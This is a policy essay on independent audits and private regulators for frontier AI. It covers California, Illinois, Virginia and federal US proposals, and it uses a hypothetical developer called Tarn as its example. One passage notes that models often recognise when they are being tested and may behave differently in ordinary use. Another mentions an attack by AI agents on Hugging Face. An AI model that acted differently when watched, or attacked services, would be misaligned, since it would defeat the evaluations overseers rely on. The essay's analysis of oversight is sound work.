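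An auditor needs a standard against which to judge Tarn's controls. Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). In accounting, that phrase refers to a large body of detailed rules that the profession has developed over decades. Auditors can borrow established standards for some of a developer's controls, such as those that protect its computers from intruders, but they have much less to borrow when judging whether a test for biological weapons risk was good enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including the audits and the evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that don't yet exist.

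Some researchers are trying to build such methods. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a prototype with interview questions for each person responsible for a system, and a scale for rating the maturity of the process and the quality of the results. Rating these separately is sensible, because Tarn could have a well-staffed testing team, clear rules for stopping a release and complete records, and Tarn 3 might still help someone make a pathogen in a way the team had never considered.

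Attesting that Tarn 3 is safe enough would be far more ambitious. As it stood in June 2026, California's SB 813 would have required independent verification organisations to be able to verify that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk. An auditor would have to measure the risk, predict how it would change and know how much was acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessors can help confirm that a developer's tests measure the relevant dangers and that the findings are sound. But it notes that whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on how people will use the model and what other risks exist at the time.

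"There is no settled science of frontier assessment," according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Testers can often prove that a model is dangerous, because one successful attempt to elicit dangerous behaviour is enough. If they fail, the model may be safe, or they may have asked the wrong questions. Models also often recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes this problem among its reasons for concern.

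An auditor could honestly attest that a named team spent 500 hours trying to get help with a pathogen from Tarn 3 and did not succeed. That would be useful to know, but many customers would take it to mean the model was safe. Financial auditors have long had this problem. Much of the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise far less.

This is awkward for Hadfield and Clark, because a regulatory market for frontier AI that opened today would mostly certify procedures, as in their biological weapons example, rather than outcomes. It could still be useful, but only if officials directly examined the private regulators' methods.

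### Access and people

Auditors can't carry out even the feasible checks unless developers give them access. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies grant this access at their own discretion, one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. Brundage and colleagues write that at the end of 2025 most evaluators could only send questions to a model and read its answers, as any customer can. With more access, they would miss fewer dangerous abilities and raise fewer false alarms.

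In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law that would give evaluators a developer's unredacted risk report, its most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. Evaluators could publish their criticisms, including of how the developer had treated them, if they kept confidential details secret. The terms of METR's review that autumn were much tighter. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

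Other leading companies have also promised to let evaluators see more of their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) rightly notes that greater access doesn't ensure useful results. An evaluator with every log but no agreed way to interpret them would know more than a customer, yet might still be unable to say whether the model was safe.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues think some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would then have to repeat part of the work, which is difficult because so few people specialise in it.

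Those people are in demand elsewhere too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says developers sometimes hire outside assessors more to add expertise or staff to their own testing than to check the company's claims. A biologist who designs a test for Tarn can't then judge it independently. Experts also change jobs quickly. Cuéllar, who helped write the 2023 call for a register, worked on the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report about verifying developers' claims and has since joined Anthropic. Ball advised on the same report and is now at OpenAI.

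In July 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Evaluators have since begun to organise. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for their work. Governor Newsom also appointed experts to advise on what should count as an adequate audit and whether the developers of the most powerful systems should have evaluators working inside the company.

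The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies chose. "Entirely" is too strong, since the UK's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models. The federation proposes a body to accredit evaluators and arrange independent funding for them. Accreditation would help buyers recognise competent evaluators, but someone would first have to define competence in this field.

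### Is it too early to license auditors?

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposes California's SB 813. In its letter, BSA (2026) points out that the state does not generally require companies to have their AI audited, and that legislators have not decided which uses of AI need an outside check or what the auditor should look for. It argues that they should settle those questions before creating a class of state-approved auditors.

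BSA also fears that early approval would favour whichever methods existed at the time. Customers and courts might trust a firm because the state had designated it, yet the bill doesn't require minimum experience, a record of similar work or independent validation of the firm's methods. The alliance would rather build on international standards, noting that the ISO committee on AI has already published more than twenty. For high-risk uses, it supports requiring companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems.

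The concern about competence is well founded, because a government that licenses firms before it can tell good testers from bad ones may make the bad ones look respectable. But BSA's alternative has the same measurement problem. If nobody knows how to estimate the chance that Tarn 3 will help a terrorist, Tarn's own impact assessment can't give a reliable figure either, and no outsider would be there to challenge it.

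Supporters of audits reply that the methods won't mature until someone has to use them. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post about New York's law, accepts that no authoritative standard exists for judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and argues that legislators should therefore require the assessment first and let officials set the minimum criteria afterwards. Anthropic took a more cautious version of this view in 2024, writing that the way to learn what works was to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control.

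California's business groups opposed AB 1405, the bill for a registry of auditors, partly because they considered the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The Assembly committee took their letter as an argument for the bill, reasoning that if the main obstacle to audits is that nobody has decided who may conduct them and by what rules, the state should decide. Firms would also struggle to gain the qualifications that BSA wants, because they can't build up a long record of audits while hardly anyone has to buy one.

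An opinion article in Fortune (2026) adds that compulsory verification would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers, who now lack a trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks. A law that guaranteed auditors customers would certainly attract more of them. It is less clear that insurers would get the basis they need, because they, like the government, lack past catastrophes to learn from.

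Other industries give each side some support. In 1962, after the thalidomide tragedy, Congress required drug companies to show that their medicines worked, and the FDA defined an adequate trial in detail only in 1970. But medical researchers had been running randomised trials since the 1940s, so they already had a method to standardise. Gujarat's pollution auditors were still inventing readings more than a decade after audits became compulsory, because nobody was checking them. A legal duty creates demand for certificates, but developers will accept inaccurate ones unless somebody checks them against the facts.

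In their Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues call this kind of choice an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is mildest for audits of whether a developer followed its own plan, because these audits use familiar methods and would show officials which promises are too vague to check. Requiring safety certificates now would be much riskier, because companies would get them before anyone knew how to tell whether they were true. BSA's objection is therefore strong against requiring certificates but fairly weak against compliance audits.

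### Conditions for a useful assessment

A duty to hire an assessor can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the science. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The centre, which campaigns on digital rights, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

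To avoid the first of these failures, auditors have to look beyond the model that customers use. Brundage and colleagues want them to examine internal use, security and how a company makes decisions about safety. An auditor who tested only the public version of Tarn 3 would miss a more capable model that Tarn kept for its own researchers, as well as a manager who routinely overruled the safety team.

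Frontier AI laws may not cover the harms that affect people most. Brundage and colleagues compared these laws with a list of four kinds of risk. California's and New York's laws partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, and fully cover information security. They leave out harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm. A developer could pass a perfect audit under either law while its product hurt many users. Legislators may have good reasons to deal with those harms separately, but a certificate should then state what the auditor did not examine.

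The findings can protect the public only if they also reach someone who can act on them. The forum post on the RAISE Act proposes banning confidentiality agreements that keep an assessor's results from regulators. Trade secrets could still be protected, since officials could receive the full report while the public read a summary. Officials would need enough skill to understand the full report, and Singer and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

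Finally, the test has to measure the right thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says this is still notoriously difficult despite a large body of research and guidance, and that experts agree on little about which risks matter most or how they would arise. A government could start with claims that auditors can already check, such as that Tarn ran the tests it promised and fixed the problems they found. It could add a claim about the model's safety once private regulators had shown, for example by finding planted flaws, that they could detect a dangerous model.

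## What have lawmakers adopted, and how close is it to a regulatory market?

By early December 2026, no US state had created a regulatory market, but two had adopted parts of one. California will approve AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor but does not appear to license the auditors. A draft federal law would do both, but Congress has not passed it. None of the three includes the part that Hadfield and Clark put first, a level of safety that the government sets and private regulators have to achieve.

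### How SB 813 shrank

The early versions of California's SB 813 came closest to the academic proposal. Fathom, the group that wants to develop independent verification organisations (IVOs), sponsored the bill. By January 2026 it had lost its 2025 liability clause but still gave IVOs a great deal of authority. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), a new state commission would decide whether an applicant's plan kept the risks from AI models acceptably low. An approved IVO would write its own requirements, certify the models that met them and decertify those that did not, and it could even adopt regulations. Such an IVO is fairly close to Hadfield and Clark's private regulator, except that Tarn would have been free to ignore it.

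The state Senate passed this version on 27 January, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*. Its listed supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals. The opponents included business groups as well as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the Children's Advocacy Institute and Consumer Attorneys of California. Consumer Attorneys, whose members sue companies on behalf of consumers, had reason to dislike the 2025 liability clause but was still listed as an opponent after the clause was removed. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". The complaint was fair, because developers that volunteered for certification would no longer get legal protection in return.

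Fathom compared IVOs to the board that writes American accounting standards and to LEED, a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings. LEED is the better comparison for a voluntary scheme, since builders seek the certificate to attract tenants. The accounting board has no rivals and doesn't inspect anyone.

By the summer the bill had changed a good deal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member commission drawn from AI businesses, universities, civil society, labour and accountancy, along with the attorney general. The commission would publish two levels of standard. A minimum compliance standard would help auditors check whether an AI system met existing California law. An advanced safety standard, which IVOs would specialise in applying, would describe a system that went well beyond the legal minimum and achieved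 "demonstrable outcomes".

This moved power from the IVOs to a public body. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, supported the bill in terms similar to Hadfield's, saying the state would set the outcomes it wanted and independent experts would verify whether AI systems achieved them. The Alliance for Secure AI liked that a commission could update its standards without waiting for new legislation.

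The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would go through the state's normal rule-making procedure, with public comment and review by the courts. TechNet added that Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own schemes, so developers might face several conflicting definitions of best practice. The Chamber's question about procedure is the most serious of these points for a regulatory market, because Hadfield and Clark's claim that such a market is more democratic than industry standards depends on the public being able to contest the outcomes.

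On 24 August legislators removed the commission and both levels of standard. BSA welcomed the changes but still opposed the bill. The Senate had approved the January version by 31 votes to 7, and on 30 August it accepted the final version by 37 to 0. The final version gave nobody the job of deciding how safe an AI system should be, which may help explain the unanimous vote. In a statement published by MLex (2026), Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said California had to take the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so". Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

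### What the signed law does

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for becoming an IVO, and procedures for losing that status, by 1 January 2028. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants employ competent people, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. It must also consider the grounds on which an IVO should lose its status, including false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

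The law sets no date for approving the first IVO. Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting at least twelve months after its approval. If the agency takes all the time it has, no report will arrive before 2029. The report has to summarise the IVO's methods and disclose relevant changes in its governance or funding, but it doesn't have to include what the IVO found or how many of its clients fell short.

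An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This bars a company from paying for a favorable result. But Tarn could still hire a different IVO next time, so its IVO would face the same pressure to please the client that undermined the audits in Gujarat.

Tarn doesn't have to hire an IVO, because the law expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading on this point.

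An audit may still matter in court. If someone sues Tarn over harm from Tarn 3, an auditor's adherence to one of the law's "identified" standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury could count a good audit in Tarn's favour and still find against it. The wording covers any audit performed to the standard, so a victim's lawyer could presumably use a bad one against Tarn.

That is a weak reason to volunteer. In the earlier example of a voluntary scheme, Tarn expected to lose an average of $20 million a year in claims, and certification cost $10 million. To cover that cost, the audit would have to halve Tarn's expected losses in court, which seems unlikely when a jury may disregard it. Tarn would need some other reason, such as a large customer that insisted on an audit.

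BSA feared that companies would buy audits defensively because a developer without one would look careless. It asked legislators to state that the absence of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The signed law includes no such statement, only a provision that failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability.

BSA also noticed that the bill never specified who "identifies" a standard, which leaves a gap now that the commission is gone. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the law doesn't establish whose decision makes a standard count in court. Judges may have to decide that, and until they do, neither the incentive nor the pressure is likely to be strong.

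### California's register of auditors

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, requires the Government Operations Agency to open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting a "covered AI audit" from then on, Xinhua reports.

Both California laws define a covered audit narrowly, as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Someone who checks whether Tarn follows the safety framework it published under SB 53 would probably have to register, because SB 53 requires the company to follow that framework. A team of biologists who try to get help with a pathogen from Tarn 3 might not have to, because they are testing the model and not Tarn's compliance. The registry could therefore leave out some of the people whose competence matters most.

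Anyone doing covered work must register, and auditors can also apply for IVO status, which is optional.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* analysed a 2025 version of the bill that had strict confidentiality rules. Exceptions let an auditor disclose a client's information in circumstances such as a court order or an official inquiry from a government regulator. Under an inquiry exception worded like that, an auditor who discovered something alarming about Tarn 3 could answer officials' questions but might have to wait to be asked.

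California has arranged to approve auditors but does not yet require any audits of frontier developers. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, but legislators removed that requirement. They also removed audit requirements from bills on companion chatbots and on biased AI in health care. As of July 2026, the Assembly committee had found no California law requiring an independent audit of an AI system.

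### Illinois requires the audit

Illinois's SB 315 covers companies that develop large frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. It largely copies California's SB 53, but also requires these companies to hire an outside auditor every year. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start in 2028 to give auditors time to prepare.

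The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs. Its report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law;
- any important deviations, the reasons for them and, where useful, recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible;
- the names of the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the firm manages such conflicts;
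- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor used;
- the lead auditor's signature.

The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency may read the reports, and developers must publish a high-level summary. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a victim can't sue under it.

This is a compliance audit of the kind that auditors can mostly carry out already. Its weakness is that Tarn writes the framework and chooses the auditor, and the reporting requirements don't call for a second firm to repeat the work. The Illinois rules have one advantage over Gujarat's old system, in which officials hardly read the reports. They will cover few enough large developers that the attorney general's staff can read every report in full, including the pages on method. Officials could at least see, for example, that one auditor had interviewed forty people and another had interviewed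 three at a similar company.

Virginia has only ordered a study. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that HB 797 directs a state commission on technology and science to recommend legislation for licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), under either an existing agency or a new one. The coalition, which backed the California laws, expects a bill in early 2027.

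### A federal licence, and a freeze on state law

On 4 June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and standards of practice, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff.

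The center would receive the audit results. It could refer problems to the attorney general or another regulator, and would publish industry-wide summaries of the findings. Officials would therefore learn about Tarn's failings even if Tarn then changed auditors.

The IVO's job would also be bigger than the auditor's in Illinois. Besides checking that Tarn had complied with the law, it would have to assess whether Tarn's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. If Tarn followed a weak plan exactly, a federal IVO could report that the plan was weak. But unless the center defined "adequate" in its standards of practice, each IVO would apply its own view, and Tarn could hire the one whose view it liked.

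The draft would also override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the override would apply to state laws on AI development, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

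If Congress passed such a law in early 2027, the freeze would last until early 2030. The freeze would probably displace the Illinois audits for their first two years, though developers would undergo federal audits instead. Its effect on California's AB 1405 is harder to predict, because the bill's registry regulates auditors rather than AI development.

The text was a discussion draft, meant to collect comments before a bill was introduced (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). A narrower bill drawn from it, with audits and transparency reports, followed on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Another bipartisan group released its own outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). On 8 December, White's *California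 state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* described Congress as seemingly unable to compromise. Neither the federal licence nor the freeze on state law is in force.

### Evaluators that the state assigns

California's next bill would give developers less choice. On 7 December 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, which would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The bill would therefore cover a company that spends that much but has no sales, which SB 53's revenue test would exempt from its stricter duties.

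The bill would require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the state's emergency office could issue orders to contain the incident. The bill would also lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, according to *RTFB*, a commentary on its text by Mowshowitz (2026).

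Bauer-Kahan's office argues that it is unclear whether SB 53 required anyone to report the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and that much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies' voluntary accounts. An evaluator working at Tarn would not have to rely on Tarn's voluntary disclosures. Mowshowitz writes that the new bill carries out the recommendations in a recent report from Newsom's administration and in places goes beyond them.

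AB 1, like the new rules in Gujarat, would stop Tarn from choosing who checked it. It would also stop evaluators from competing for clients, so it resembles bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners in large banks more than a regulatory market. An evaluator who spent every day at Tarn could still grow lenient, as inspectors in the supply-chain audits seemed to when they returned to a factory.

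A second new bill, Josh Becker's SB 27, would limit how much computing power developers devote to AI that improves itself. According to White, independent evaluators would verify developers' monthly reports on how they divided computing power between safety and other research. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports both bills. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Newsom and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, have both expressed support for new measures. AB 1 therefore starts with better prospects than SB 1047 had in 2024. But the legislature will not begin serious work on it until 4 January 2027, and SB 813 lost its commission and standards only days before the final vote.

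### Measured against the original design

Hadfield and Clark's market has five parts. The table compares them with each of the laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Does government set the outcome? | Does it license the private body? | Must developers hire one? | Do private bodies compete for clients? | Who checks them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, summer 2026 version | Partly, through a commission's standards | Yes | No | Yes | The state could withdraw approval |
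| SB 813, as signed | No | Yes, under criteria due by 2028 | No | Yes | The state can withdraw approval; yearly reports on methods |
| AB 1405 | No | It registers auditors | No | Yes | The state keeps the registry |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Apparently not | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes | State officials can read the audit reports |
| Virginia HB 797 | No | A study only | No | Not yet | Nobody yet |
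| Great American AI Act draft | Partly, through legal duties but no stated level of risk | Yes | Yes, twice a year | Yes | A federal center receives results and can revoke licences |
| California AB 1, as introduced | Partly, through new safety duties | The state assigns evaluators | Yes, for large developers | No | The state chooses them |

The federal draft is the closest to a regulatory market. It would license private regulators, require developers to use them and let a government office see the results, so there would at least be evidence if a regulator was lenient. Illinois requires developers to buy an audit and lets auditors compete to sell it, but no licence limits how far an auditor can go to please a client. California provides for licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) but doesn't require developers to hire them. A developer could combine the two systems by hiring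 a California IVO for its Illinois audit, if California approves one in time. SB 813 encourages this by telling the agency to avoid duplicate audits where practicable.

The first column is the most important, and the version of SB 813 that legislators abandoned comes closest to filling it. Under the signed law, each applicant proposes its own metrics, and the state judges whether the applicant is competent to use them. Developers and the people they hire therefore still largely decide the political question of how much risk to accept, as they did when Hadfield and Clark wrote. Officials also have little besides misconduct and paperwork to consider when deciding whether to withdraw an IVO's approval.

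### What the developers want

The leading developers have moved towards compulsory audits faster than their trade associations. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI also backed California's SB 813 and AB 1405, while BSA, a trade association it belongs to, opposed them. OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements.

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states would pass matching laws until these amounted to a national standard. MultiState finds that the definitions in California, New York and Illinois are already nearly identical. Matching laws suit a large developer, which would rather meet one set of rules than fifty. An annual check that the developer has followed its own framework also costs little compared with a training run. Support for SB 315 is therefore only modest evidence that a developer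 would accept a private regulator that could demand expensive new tests.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for much more. He wanted an outside body to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and thought the authorities should block or reverse the release of any model that failed to meet high standards. This amounts to licensing models, and neither Illinois's law nor SB 813 gives an auditor such a veto.

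Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which let Boeing's own employees approve much of the 737 MAX. Anthropic's accompanying framework seems written with that danger in mind, since it would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. It also suggests that governments explore licences for evaluators and pay them directly or from a pooled fund. Neither California nor Illinois has adopted pooled funding.

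Some employees, speaking for themselves, would go further than their employers have so far. Mowshowitz lists OpenAI staff who have welcomed AB 1, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called the new California bills urgent and hoped Google would support them. The companies will have to take their own positions once legislators start deciding how much an assigned evaluator may see and whether anyone must act on the evaluator's findings.
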